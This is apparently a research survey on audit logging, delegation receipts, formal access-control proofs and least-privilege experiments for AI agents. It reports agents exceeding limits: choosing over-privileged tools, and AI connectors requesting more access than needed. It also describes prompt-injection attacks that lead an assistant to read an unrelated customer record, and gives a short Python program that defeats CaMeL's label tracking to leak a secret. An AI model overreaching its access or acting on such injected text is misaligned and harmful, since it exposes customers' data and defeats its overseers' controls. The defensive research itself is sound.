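| Action and resource | Type and place of event | Activity and entity | `methodName`, `resourceName` |
| Decision | Optional | No standard term | `authorizationInfo` |
| Fields returned and withheld | Not required | No standard term | No field common to all services |
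| Outcome | Required | No standard term | `status` |

The information in the row about fields would answer Marta's question, but all three formats cover it least. Her company's developers would have to add it themselves.

### Making changes detectable

An attacker who takes over an agent has a reason to erase the evidence from the log, and so does a careless administrator. Tamper evidence makes changes to a log detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. It depends on a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and finding another input with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice.

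1. The logging software hashes the first record.
2. It hashes each later record together with the previous hash. For record $r_n$, the new hash is $h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$, where $\|$ means joining the two end to end.
3. Every few minutes, it signs the latest hash with a private key that the agents can't use.
4. It sends the signed hash to somebody outside the company's control, such as an auditor.

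If someone deletes "removed `national_id`" from record 5,000, that record's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, but the result wouldn't match the auditor's copy. The auditor's copy also exposes the removal of the newest records, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that looks valid. Changes to records added since the last signed hash will escape notice if they are made before the next one goes out, so sending signed hashes more often leaves less time for undetected changes. Append-only storage also helps prevent tampering by blocking edits and deletions.

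Checking one record in a long chain means hashing every record between it and a trusted hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs' hashes in pairs, until one root remains. For four records with hashes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$,

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\big).$$

To prove that the third record is in the log, the company supplies $d$ and $H(a \,\|\, b)$, and the auditor recalculates the root. The proof grows very slowly as the log grows. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports a 448-byte proof, made up of 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, for a log of 10,000 entries. A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's. Public logs of website certificates have used this structure for years.

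Zhang applies it to agents on a person's own computer, where no service provider keeps a log. The system, PunkGo, puts a small trusted program between the agent and its actions. It handled about 400 actions a second, with a median delay under 1.3 milliseconds. An agent can't alter past entries through PunkGo, but someone with full control of the machine can stop the program, edit the stored records and build a new tree. Zhang's design doesn't try to defend against that attacker. PunkGo also doesn't yet compare its roots with copies held elsewhere, so a compromised component could show different histories to different people.

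These methods protect only records that exist. If a call bypasses the enforcement point, it leaves no entry, and the hashes still verify. Dana's company could look for missing records by comparing two independent counts. If the database served 41 reads to the assistant's account and the gateway logged 40, one call bypassed the gateway. An intact hash chain can also contain false records. When an agent runs a command, PunkGo stores a fingerprint of the output the caller submitted, which doesn't establish that the command produced that output.

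### A signed receipt for each step

Hash chains protect a log after it is written, but they don't ensure that the recorded information was true. If the translation agent belongs to another company, Dana's company depends on that company's authorization server to report the delegation chain accurately. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, proposes that each server sign a receipt when it adds an agent to the chain. Under his separate proposal for hop proofs, the agent would sign.

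For Marta's ticket, Dana's company would issue the first receipt, naming Dana as the subject and `ticket-assistant` as the actor. The translation company's server would verify it, leave it untouched and add a second. Shortened, the new receipt would look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "translation-company-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "iss": "translation-company-login",
    "sub": "translation-agent"
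  },
  "prh": "hash of the ticket-assistant receipt",
  "token_id": "identifier of the new token"
}
```

The token carries both receipts, newest first. The support system checks that it trusts each issuer, that the signatures are valid, that `prh` matches the older receipt and that the receipts agree with the token's actor claim. The translation company can't forge the first receipt because it doesn't have the signing key of Dana's company. Software that stores the receipts has to preserve them byte for byte, because even a formatting change makes the hash check fail. Many logging systems reformat the data they receive, so they can cause this failure.

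McGuinness acknowledges several limits. A valid set of receipts doesn't prove which scope, target service or lifetime an earlier token had, so Dana's company would have to log those separately. If an attacker takes over the server that issues the current token, they can use it to wrap genuine old receipts in a new token for the same agents. Receipts are also optional and may cover only the most recent steps, although an issuer can declare the set complete. Each company that receives a token learns something about the others' internal services. The proposal is an individual, experimental draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 29 October.

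A signature also can't show that anybody wanted the result. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key holder signed something, which cryptography provides, from proof that a person understood and intended a particular effect. Dana asked for a summary, but if an injected sentence in the ticket led the assistant to open record 4413 as well, every signature on that call could still be genuine. Surapani and colleagues don't expect more cryptography to help. They suggest asking the person to approve consequential actions, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

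### Which logging duties apply now

The EU's AI Act, the law most often cited in papers on agent logs, doesn't yet require them. Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 sets a minimum retention period of six months. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the date Zhang gives, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's notice *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

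| Rules | Systems covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | Not yet in application |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Systems that process personal data within its reach | In force; sets no log format |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Systems holding covered electronic health information | In force; requires audit controls |
| PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | Systems that handle payment card data | In force through contracts; requires logs |
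| NIST's catalogue | US federal agencies' systems | In force for agencies, voluntary for most companies |

Dana's assistant would probably stay outside the AI Act's high-risk category even in 2028, because summarising support tickets isn't a listed use. That could change if the company used the same tool to assess its support staff. Surapani and colleagues explain that even in listed areas, the Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision, unless the system profiles people.

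If Marta or the company falls under the GDPR, the company must have a documented legal basis for using her data, respond when she asks for access to it and identify breaches. A good log makes these duties easier to meet, though the law doesn't prescribe one for agents. Surapani and colleagues observe that the existing rules are written for one application and one transaction, whereas an agent's task can leave traces in several companies' systems.

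### What the log exposes

A log that stores complete tool responses can undo the redaction. If the gateway writes the support system's original response to a debugging log before filtering it, the log will contain Marta's identity number, and more people may be able to read it there. Logging search terms can also expose personal data, since a query for `marta.silva@example.com` puts her email address in the log even when the result masks it. NIST warns about audit trails that record inputs. Its catalogue also has a control enhancement for limiting the personal information in audit records, which myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists in the privacy baseline.

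Dana's record avoids most of this by storing field names but not their values. Replacing the identity number with its hash would protect it poorly, because an ordinary computer can hash every nine-digit number in minutes and find the match. Sometimes an investigator needs the content, for instance to see what text misled the model. The company could keep the redacted response and the wording of Dana's request in a separate encrypted store that fewer people can read and that is deleted sooner, and put only the task identifier in the main log.

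The log also shows how Dana works. From a few months of entries, a manager could work out when she starts, how quickly she handles complaints and which customers she keeps returning to. NIST notes that patterns and times of use can reveal information about individuals. Employees may reasonably accept a log used to investigate data access but object if it is also used to measure their productivity, so the company should state what the log may be used for and record who reads it and why.

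NIST advises that the people who administer access control shouldn't also administer the audit system. Omar decides what the assistant may connect to, so he should not be able to edit or delete its log. He will still need to see errors, but he can usually do that in a view that omits customer and employee names.

Retention is harder with a tamper-evident log because the company must keep each record's hash to preserve the chain after deleting the text. Each record also needs to include a long random value, which the company deletes with the text. Otherwise, someone could test guesses about the deleted text against the hash.

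No retention period suits everyone. A short period limits what a thief can take and how long Dana's working habits stay on file, but people often ask about their data months later. With a 90-day period, the company would have deleted the 5 December record on 5 March, five days before Marta wrote.

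## What has been proved about delegation and enforcement

If its assumptions hold, a proof can show that the translation agent will stay within Dana's authority in every run, even when a ticket contains an attack nobody has seen before, whereas an audit log can show only that the agent did so on a particular day. Such proofs can be only a few lines long, but making their assumptions true in a real company takes much more work.

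### Authority as a set of effects

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes a model called AGAC, short for agentic access control. It describes authority by effects, such as reading a record, disclosing a document to somebody or spending money, instead of by tool permissions. For example, a permission would be written as "disclose summary S to Alice" instead of the tool scope `mail.send`, so it would stay the same if the company changed its mail software.

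In AGAC, an agent's authority comes only from a grant, which somebody issues for one task before the agent starts. Its main parts are:

- *C*, the set of effects the agent may cause;
- *O*, facts that must be true before data leaves, such as a manager's approval (AGAC calls these obligations, but they are preconditions, not instructions to the enforcement point);
- *X*, limits on which sources may settle details the grant leaves open, so that the staff directory may supply Alice's address but a ticket may not;
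- *Δ*, conditions such as an expiry time, a budget or a maximum number of further delegations.

To compare a tool call with a grant, the enforcement point needs an effect contract, which is a signed list of every effect the call could have. If $\kappa(c)$ is the contract for call $c$, the enforcement point permits the call only if $\kappa(c) \subseteq C$ and the grant's other conditions hold. It refuses any call without a contract. It also refuses a message to Alice if the mail service's contract doesn't distinguish between recipients, because that contract must list disclosure to anyone as a possible effect.

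### Attenuation along a chain

Suppose Dana's grant is $\gamma_0$ and her assistant issues a narrower grant to the translation agent. AGAC writes $\gamma' \preceq \gamma$ when a new grant $\gamma'$ is no broader than the old one, which requires

$$C' \subseteq C, \qquad O \subseteq O', \qquad X \subseteq X', \qquad \Delta' \Rightarrow \Delta.$$

The new grant may drop effects but not add any. It may add preconditions and limits but not drop any, and it can be valid only when the old grant is.

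The attenuation theorem assumes that every delegation follows this rule, and that an enforcement point verifies each grant and checks each call against it. Under those assumptions, no agent in the chain can get permission for an effect outside Dana's original set $C_0$. The proof is by induction:

1. Dana's grant is no broader than itself, so $\gamma_0 \preceq \gamma_0$.
2. Suppose the grant after $n$ delegations satisfies $\gamma_n \preceq \gamma_0$. The next agent receives $\gamma_{n+1} \preceq \gamma_n$, so $C_{n+1} \subseteq C_n \subseteq C_0$. The same reasoning applies to the other three parts, so $\gamma_{n+1} \preceq \gamma_0$.
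3. Every grant in the chain is therefore no broader than Dana's. The enforcement point permits only effects in the grant that an agent presents, and all of those are in $C_0$.

If $C_0$ contains only the permissions to read customer 4412's tickets and show Dana a summary, neither agent can get permission to read record 4413, no matter what the text of a ticket leads it to try.

Ordinary OAuth tokens don't satisfy the premises, because token exchange doesn't require attenuation and scopes don't list effects. Verification speed is less of an obstacle. Wei and Xiong cite a report on cA2A, an extension to a protocol for communication between agents. The report describes attenuation checks on 5,400 generated chains, with verification taking about 0.22 milliseconds per step. Wei and Xiong think the missing piece is a shared vocabulary for what each step narrows.

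### Why a ticket can't widen a grant

AGAC also proves that data cannot widen authority. Grants and effect contracts are signed, and the enforcement point verifies the signatures. Everything else, including tickets, tool results and messages from other agents, counts as data. Whatever the data contains, every effect the enforcement point permits is in *C*.

The proof follows an injected instruction from the ticket to the enforcement point. Text in a ticket can influence which call the model makes and with what arguments, but the enforcement point checks the call it receives against a grant and a contract that the ticket can't alter. A sentence claiming that Dana has approved more access has no valid signature, so it doesn't extend the agent's access.

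An attacker can still influence choices that the grant leaves open. If the grant permits sending the summary to either Alice or Bob, an injected sentence may lead the assistant to choose Bob. If it permits only Alice, and the contract distinguishes recipients, the enforcement point blocks any message to Bob. The attacker may still be able to make the assistant send Alice the summary twice or not at all. The theorem limits which effects can happen, but not how often they happen or whether Dana gets a useful summary.

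### How "send this to Alice" becomes "send mail"

A restriction can disappear as it passes from one system to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one approved summary, S, to Alice. Adapted to Dana's company, the restriction might change like this:

| Stage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Dana's approval | Send S to Alice |
| Written policy | Send S, with Alice as the only recipient |
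| Access token | `mail.send` |
| Mail service's check | Any message sent with a valid token |

If an injected instruction leads the assistant to send S to Bob, the mail service checks the token correctly and delivers the message. The written policy was also correct, but the company left out the restriction when it turned the policy into a token.

Zhou and Zhang express the condition that rules this out as

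$$\alpha\big(\mathcal{E}(M(P))\big) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

Here *P* is the approved policy, and $M(P)$ is the set of tokens and checks that implement it. $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is everything those controls would allow, including a request that delivers S to `bob@example.com`. The function $\alpha$ translates such technical events into the policy's terms, in this case "send S to Bob". $[\![P]\!]$ is what the policy allows, which is only "send S to Alice". The left side includes sending S to Bob and the right side doesn't, so the condition fails. It would fail even if nobody ever wrote to Bob, because it depends on what the controls allow.

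Software can check the condition automatically if the policy and the tool descriptions are written in a sufficiently restricted language, $\alpha$ includes every possible effect, and the tool has no unchecked route to the outside. The condition doesn't ensure that a tool is useful, since a mail service that refused every message would satisfy it. Checking it also wouldn't detect that Dana named the wrong Alice.

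AGAC extends this to a chain of enforcement points, which allows only what every point in it allows. The company could therefore keep the broad `mail.send` token if every message first passed through a gateway that checked its content and recipient. Without that gateway, the request itself has to carry the restriction. Wei and Xiong propose four fields for this: a data label, a fingerprint of the rules in force, the grant's version and a sequence number. Neither MCP nor the A2A protocol defines these fields.

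### Two agents and one purchase

Attenuation doesn't protect a limit that several agents share. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to order one card reader for Marta, and the assistant allows two purchasing agents to buy one each. If both do, Marta receives two card readers, even though neither grant is broader than Dana's and neither agent exceeds its own grant. Zhou and Zhang use a similar case to show that a valid credential doesn't establish that an action is still authorised.

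The remedy is a ledger that the agents share. Before buying anything, an agent has to reserve part of the budget *B*, and the ledger accepts the reservation only if afterwards

$$\text{reserved} + \text{committed} \le B.$$

AGAC's budget theorem states that the number of completed purchases never exceeds *B*, however many agents take part. The proof shows that the sum of reserved and committed units never exceeds *B*. Both counts start at zero, and the ledger rejects any reservation that would push the sum above *B*. Completing a purchase moves one unit from "reserved" to "committed", which leaves the sum unchanged. Checking the budget and making the reservation must be one indivisible step, or two agents could both see one unit left and each reserve it.

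If the shop doesn't answer an order, an agent that retries may buy twice, because the first order may have gone through. An identifier that stays the same across attempts lets the shop recognise a repeated order. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, perhaps by splitting the order or using another shop, and the new order then has a new identifier. AGAC's ledger would refuse the new order, because it keeps counting the first one against the budget until somebody establishes what happened to it. If the ledger is unavailable, purchases have to stop.

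The theorem covers one task at a time. Somebody who splits a job into *n* tasks, each with its own budget of *B*, can spend *nB* in total. To prevent this, the company also needs a limit on each person's total across all tasks.

### What OBPE's propositions cover

OBPE, the proxy that filters Dana's customer search, turns the matching rules into a plan for each call. The plan specifies whether to allow the call, how to narrow the query and what to remove from the response. Millstone and colleagues prove three propositions about these plans.

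| Proposition | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The same rules produce the same plan in any order | Differences in what the backend returns |
| Restrictions | Once the owner's policy permits a call, adding a restriction never enlarges the plan | New "permit" rules, partial masks and pattern matching |
| Owner's ceiling | The plan with an agent policy is no broader than the plan without one | Mistakes in the owner's policy |

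The proofs rely on how restrictions combine. OBPE keeps only the fields that appear on every list, joins filters with "and" and uses the lowest limit on the number of records. If the owner allows 500 records and the agent policy allows 20, the limit is 20 whichever is applied first, and adding a rule that allows 50 does not change it.

A narrower plan can still return a record that the broader one would have left out. Suppose both plans return the first 20 customers that match, but the agent policy adds the condition that they must have open tickets. Customers who weren't among the original 20 can then take the place of those without open tickets. The owner's policy already allowed the assistant to see these customers, so this doesn't contradict the propositions, which compare what plans permit, not the pages they return.

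The propositions also require the proxy to have access to each complete request and response, identify the calling agent, use fixed versions of the policies and reject any query whose conditions it can't combine correctly. The last requirement was not met in the paper's tests, where a fault in the simulated backend broadened a filter in 65 runs.

### Why removing a field isn't noninterference

Noninterference is a stronger guarantee: changing secret information never changes anything that an unauthorised observer can see. If *F* is the system and $x$ and $y$ are two complete sets of inputs,

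$$x =_{\text{vis}} y \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) =_{\text{vis}} F(y),$$

where $=_{\text{vis}}$ means that the two sides agree on everything the observer may see.

Searching a hidden field and counting the matches breaks noninterference. Suppose two copies of the customer database differ only in Marta's email address, which is `marta.silva@example.com` in one and `office@example.com` in the other. A search for "silva" finds one match in the first copy and none in the second, although OBPE removes the address from both responses. Checking one response can establish that the address is absent, but establishing noninterference requires comparing pairs of runs, which OBPE's propositions don't do.

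Even noninterference wouldn't prevent every correct guess. An agent that infers Marta's address from her name wouldn't violate it, because the agent would make the same guess whatever the hidden address was.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove noninterference for a small programming language designed for agents. Every value carries a label that shows whether it is secret or untrusted, and results inherit the labels of the values that produced them. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes and runs during a task. The proof has been checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and the theorem applies directly to the software that runs the agents.

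The theorem has two qualifications. It compares the probabilities of outputs, not single outputs, because language models respond randomly. It also allows a program to leak information by whether it finishes, as most such theorems do.

Garby and colleagues also show how easily informal label tracking fails. CaMeL, an earlier defence, tracks labels through code that a model writes. In essence, this program defeats it:

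```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 10000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "rich")
```

CaMeL labels a variable as secret when the program changes it under a secret condition. If the balance is above 10,000, `tmp` becomes false and secret. The program then skips the change to `rich`, which stays true and unlabeled, so CaMeL allows the email. Otherwise, `rich` becomes false and the program sends nothing. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is above 10,000, although CaMeL would have blocked an email sent directly under that condition.

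### Adding delegation to existing access rules

AGAC asks companies to describe authority in a new way. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, instead add agents to the relationship-based rules a company already has. The overlay keeps the rule that lets Dana view her team's accounts and adds a second route for agents:

$$\text{may view} = \text{old viewers} \cup (\text{agents in scope} \cap \text{agents delegated by a viewer}).$$

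A "scope" here is an area of work, such as support for the northern region, not a permission in an OAuth token. An agent is in scope while it has an active session there. The delegation may pass through several agents and carry conditions such as an expiry time.

Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay leaves every existing user's permissions unchanged. Their main theorem is that an agent can view a record only if there is a person who may view it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent, and an active session in a matching scope. The agent therefore loses access when no such combination remains. The proofs assume that agents are a separate type from people and that the rule for who may delegate is no broader than the original permission.

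The theorem guarantees that *some* authorised person delegated the access, but not that this person made the request. Suppose Priya is allowed to view record 5120 and Dana is not, and both use `ticket-assistant` in the same scope. The published check includes only the agent and the record, so it would allow the assistant to open 5120 through Priya's delegation even when answering a question from Dana. Giving each user's copy of the assistant a separate identity would avoid this.

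In tests on synthetic document-sharing and chat systems, the overlay increased the median time for a check by at most 32%. The mean more than doubled in the largest systems because a minority of checks became much slower.

### Revoking one of several delegations

An agent with several sources of authority complicates revocation too. Suppose Priya's invoicing agent also uses the translation agent, which in turn uses a glossary agent:

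```text
Dana  → ticket-assistant → translation-agent → glossary-agent
Priya → invoicing-agent  → translation-agent
```

If `ticket-assistant` withdraws its delegation, the translation agent should keep the authority it received through Priya. Cancelling the whole branch below the withdrawn delegation would interrupt her work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose authority as

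$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

*G* is the graph of delegations, *e* is the withdrawn delegation, and $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point through a chain of delegations. The formula gives the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal but not after it.

Removing *e* makes an agent unreachable exactly when every chain leading to it uses *e*, because the removal breaks the chains that use *e* and leaves any others intact.

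| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| `ticket-assistant` → `translation-agent` | None |
| `invoicing-agent` → `translation-agent` | None |
| Both | `translation-agent` and `glossary-agent` |

The last row shows why software can't calculate simultaneous withdrawals separately and add up the results. Each calculation on the original graph revokes nobody, so both agents would keep their access. In simulations on random graphs, this shortcut left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of cases. Revocation also fails if the glossary agent belongs to another company and the revocation stops at the boundary of Dana's company, because the agent keeps working although nobody authorises it any more.

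VERA's rule applies to one permission at a time and assumes any surviving chain is enough. If the company required both Dana and Priya to approve, losing either approval should end the access, and the formula would be wrong. The result is also exact only for withdrawals that have reached a service, and VERA doesn't address how quickly they get there.

Revocation also can't undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang note that once an agent has submitted a request, stopping the request requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out. If the translation agent has already received Marta's ticket, cancelling its access prevents further reads but doesn't remove the text.

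### When the assumptions fail

AGAC's guarantee about what actually happens holds only if every effect contract is complete. Suppose a mail service starts copying messages to an analytics company without changing the tool's name or arguments. The old contract doesn't list that disclosure, so the enforcement point permits a message to Alice and the analytics company receives it too. Wei and Xiong tie each signed contract to a version of the service, but this catches the change only if the service reports a new version. They acknowledge that contracts for outside services are assembled from evidence rather than proved.

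An output schema wouldn't reveal the copying, and few tools declare one. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers did.

The proofs also assume that every path to the data is checked. If the assistant can run a script that queries the support database directly, the theorems about the gateway still hold but don't cover what the script reads.

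Dishonest or mistaken policy authors are harder to guard against. OBPE excludes malicious authors from its threat model. If the owner's policy and the agent's policy both list `national_id` as a field to keep, all three propositions still hold and the assistant receives the number. Software can find rules that conflict or never apply, but it can't detect that nobody meant to release this field. In AGAC, an attacker who steals a contract signer's key can issue false contracts for that service until the company revokes the key.

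### Authorization and alignment

Wei and Xiong conclude that the control plane for agents, the part of the system that decides what the rest may do, should be authorization rather than alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). AGAC's proofs don't depend on how the model behaves, so its limits on permitted effects would hold even if an attacker had tampered with the model.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) supports part of this thesis. It argues that a filter can in principle recognise a toxic message from its text alone, because the content makes it harmful, whereas the harm in a tool call depends on what the user authorised and where the instruction came from. The call `read_customer(id=4413)` looks the same whether the instruction came from Dana or from the text of a ticket. This is a good argument against relying on a filter that sees only the model's output. The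 host could tell the model what Dana authorised, but the company would then depend on the model to apply the limit correctly.

A correct limit doesn't ensure a good result. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, separate whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user wanted. Software can answer the first question with yes or no. Intent has no formal definition, so they argue that a system can only estimate it, and that even feedback afterwards is unreliable because people judge by how things turned out. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) distinguishes exceeding an authorization from causing direct harm, since an agent can exceed its authorization without causing such harm. An agent can also cause harm while staying within its authorization. If Dana's grant lets the assistant close tickets, the assistant could close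 Marta's complaint without solving her problem and still satisfy every theorem in AGAC.

A correct refusal can also leave the user worse off. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat and then has to send application documents. The letting agency's agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification, which the user hasn't authorised. A security monitor stops the process, as it should, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want recovery steps attached to the agent's credential, so that an agent authorised to start a task also has a way to deal with its failure.

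They would also require more confidence in the user's intent before an action that is hard to reverse. AGAC similarly requires fresh approval from a person for payments, disclosures and physical actions that nobody can undo. Both proposals therefore remain exposed to the careless approvals that Bucci and colleagues expect.

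## Experiments on limiting an agent to its task

The attenuation theorem guarantees that every agent stays within Dana's original grant, but it doesn't determine how broad that grant should be. The theorem holds equally for a grant covering all 12,000 customers in her region and one covering only Marta. To choose a narrower grant, someone has to predict what access a task needs before the agent does it. Agents are often poor judges of this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

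### Matching tools to a task description

In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) have the authorization server decide which scopes to grant an agent. A trusted proxy sends the server the user's own words along with the agent's request for scopes. A language model then uses the description of each requested tool to judge whether the tool suits the task. If Dana's assistant asked for an export tool to summarise tickets, the server should leave the export scope out of the token.

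The researchers found no suitable test data, so they built some from 12 public MCP servers. GPT-4o wrote 1,056 tasks each for jobs needing one, two and three tools, with instructions to imply the tools without asking for them directly. The matcher, also GPT-4o, judged equal numbers of right and wrong tool requests. Most of the wrong tools came from the same server as the right one, which made them plausible. The baseline was a simpler method that compared each tool's description with a description of an ideal tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

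| Method | Tools the task needs | Needed tools refused | Unneeded tools approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing descriptions | 1 | 45% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 43% | 13% |

Only the errors in the last column expose data. The refusals stop work, and jobs that need more tools are more likely to fail because the refusal of any one tool can stop a job. Measured per task, the refusal rate for three-tool jobs reached 78%.

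On Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks describe their steps more explicitly, GPT-4o refused only 14% of the needed tools in three-tool jobs, but it approved about a fifth of the unneeded ones in jobs of every size. A company can't tell from these results which kind of error it would see more often. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But the unneeded tools were chosen at random, whereas an attacker would pick one that sounded right.

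Even a correct match can't narrow a scope that is too broad for the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of moving a quarter of one bank account's balance to another account, which no fixed scope can express because the amount depends on the balance. The paper proposes that servers treat the task as the authorization and accept only operations that follow from it.

### The smallest permission for a plan

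Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's plan instead of the user's sentence. Once the agent has listed the calls it intends to make, choosing scopes becomes a mathematical problem:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v,$$

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope allows each call. Here $x_v$ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

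Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can allow more operations than necessary. Suppose one scope allows four ticket operations, another allows six customer operations, and a third allows eight operations, including the two that Dana's assistant needs. The solver picks the third scope because the other two together allow ten operations. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

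The researchers tested the solver on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, they gave five language models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked for the least privilege. On jobs that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations on average than the solver's. The excess was 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 119% for Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. The solver and its checks added 1–6% to the running time.

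The comparison treats the solver's answer as correct by definition, but that answer depends on what the solver minimizes. Counting operations gives deleting a mailbox the same weight as listing its labels. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two sets of scopes could tie for best while one exposes Marta's attachments and the other exposes her contact details.

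Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for popular services in late 2025. Six of the nine configurations requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only the ability to read email but requested permission to modify and delete it.

MiniScope finds the least privilege a plan needs, which may be more than the task needs. In the paper's example, an email tells the assistant to delete the message after replying. The assistant adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope determines that this requires full access to the mailbox, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. If the injected call falls within a permission the user has already granted, no prompt appears, so Dana's assistant could still open record 4413. The experiments measured permissions, delay and the number of prompts,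 but not how often attacks succeed.

### Predicting what a person would share

Another way to reduce permission prompts is to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants could share or refuse each piece of data, either once or always. The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini predict a participant's remaining answers from their earlier ones and from predictions based on people who had answered similarly.

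The combined method was right 85.1% of the time. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, which would expose data, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Approving every request would have been right 69% of the time, because people allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests. Without a record of a person's earlier answers, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than approving everything, though it would have exposed far less data. Restricting answers to those given with high confidence raised accuracy to 94.4% but left about three-quarters of the requests to the user.

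The test included only firm answers ("always" and "never"), so it left out cases where people wanted to be asked again. A model that predicted perfectly would still repeat people's mistakes, because it learns what they share rather than what the task requires. Participants were also deciding about their own data, whereas Dana would be deciding about Marta's.

### Checking each call under attack

Most work on prompt injection uses the benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024), in which an agent carries out simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. It did what the attacker wanted in 48% of the attacked cases.

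Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a check between the agent and its tools. The rules cover the values in a call as well as the tool's name. In simplified form, Dana's request might produce these:

```text
allow read_customer  when id = 4412
allow search_tickets when customer = 4412
block everything else
```

Many agent toolkits don't check values in this way. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the frameworks it audited controlled which tools an agent had, but by default didn't authorise each call.

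A language model writes Progent's first set of rules from the user's request and may propose changes after each tool result, because an agent often learns what it needs as it works. An injected instruction can also influence these proposals, so a solver, which is software that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones. Progent applies the new rules if they only remove permissions, but the change needs approval if they allow any call that the old rules blocked.

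| Test (2025) | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, main test | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |

These results come from a weak setting, in which software approved every expansion automatically. On AgentDojo, attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and each expansion. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

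Shi and colleagues report that Progent left task completion about the same when there were no attacks and improved it under attack. However, completion under attack is an imperfect measure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill to be paid, so an agent can ignore the attacker and still fail the task.

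Progent doesn't control what an agent writes. If Marta's ticket leads the assistant to put a false statement in the summary, Progent won't block it, because the assistant has made no forbidden call.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, the 2025 design whose label tracking Garby and colleagues defeated, separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. For Dana, the program might be:

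```python
record = read_customer(4412)
summary = reader("Summarise the open tickets", record)
show(summary, to="dana")
```

The `reader` is a second model that processes untrusted text and has no tools. The order of the steps is fixed before either model sees Marta's ticket, so a sentence in the ticket can't add a call to fetch record 4413, though it could still change the summary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that an interpreter also tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every call. It can therefore block an email to an address that came from a ticket.

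According to the same paper, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in completed tasks as "comparatively modest". Shi and colleagues count both this loss and the need to rebuild the agent as drawbacks.

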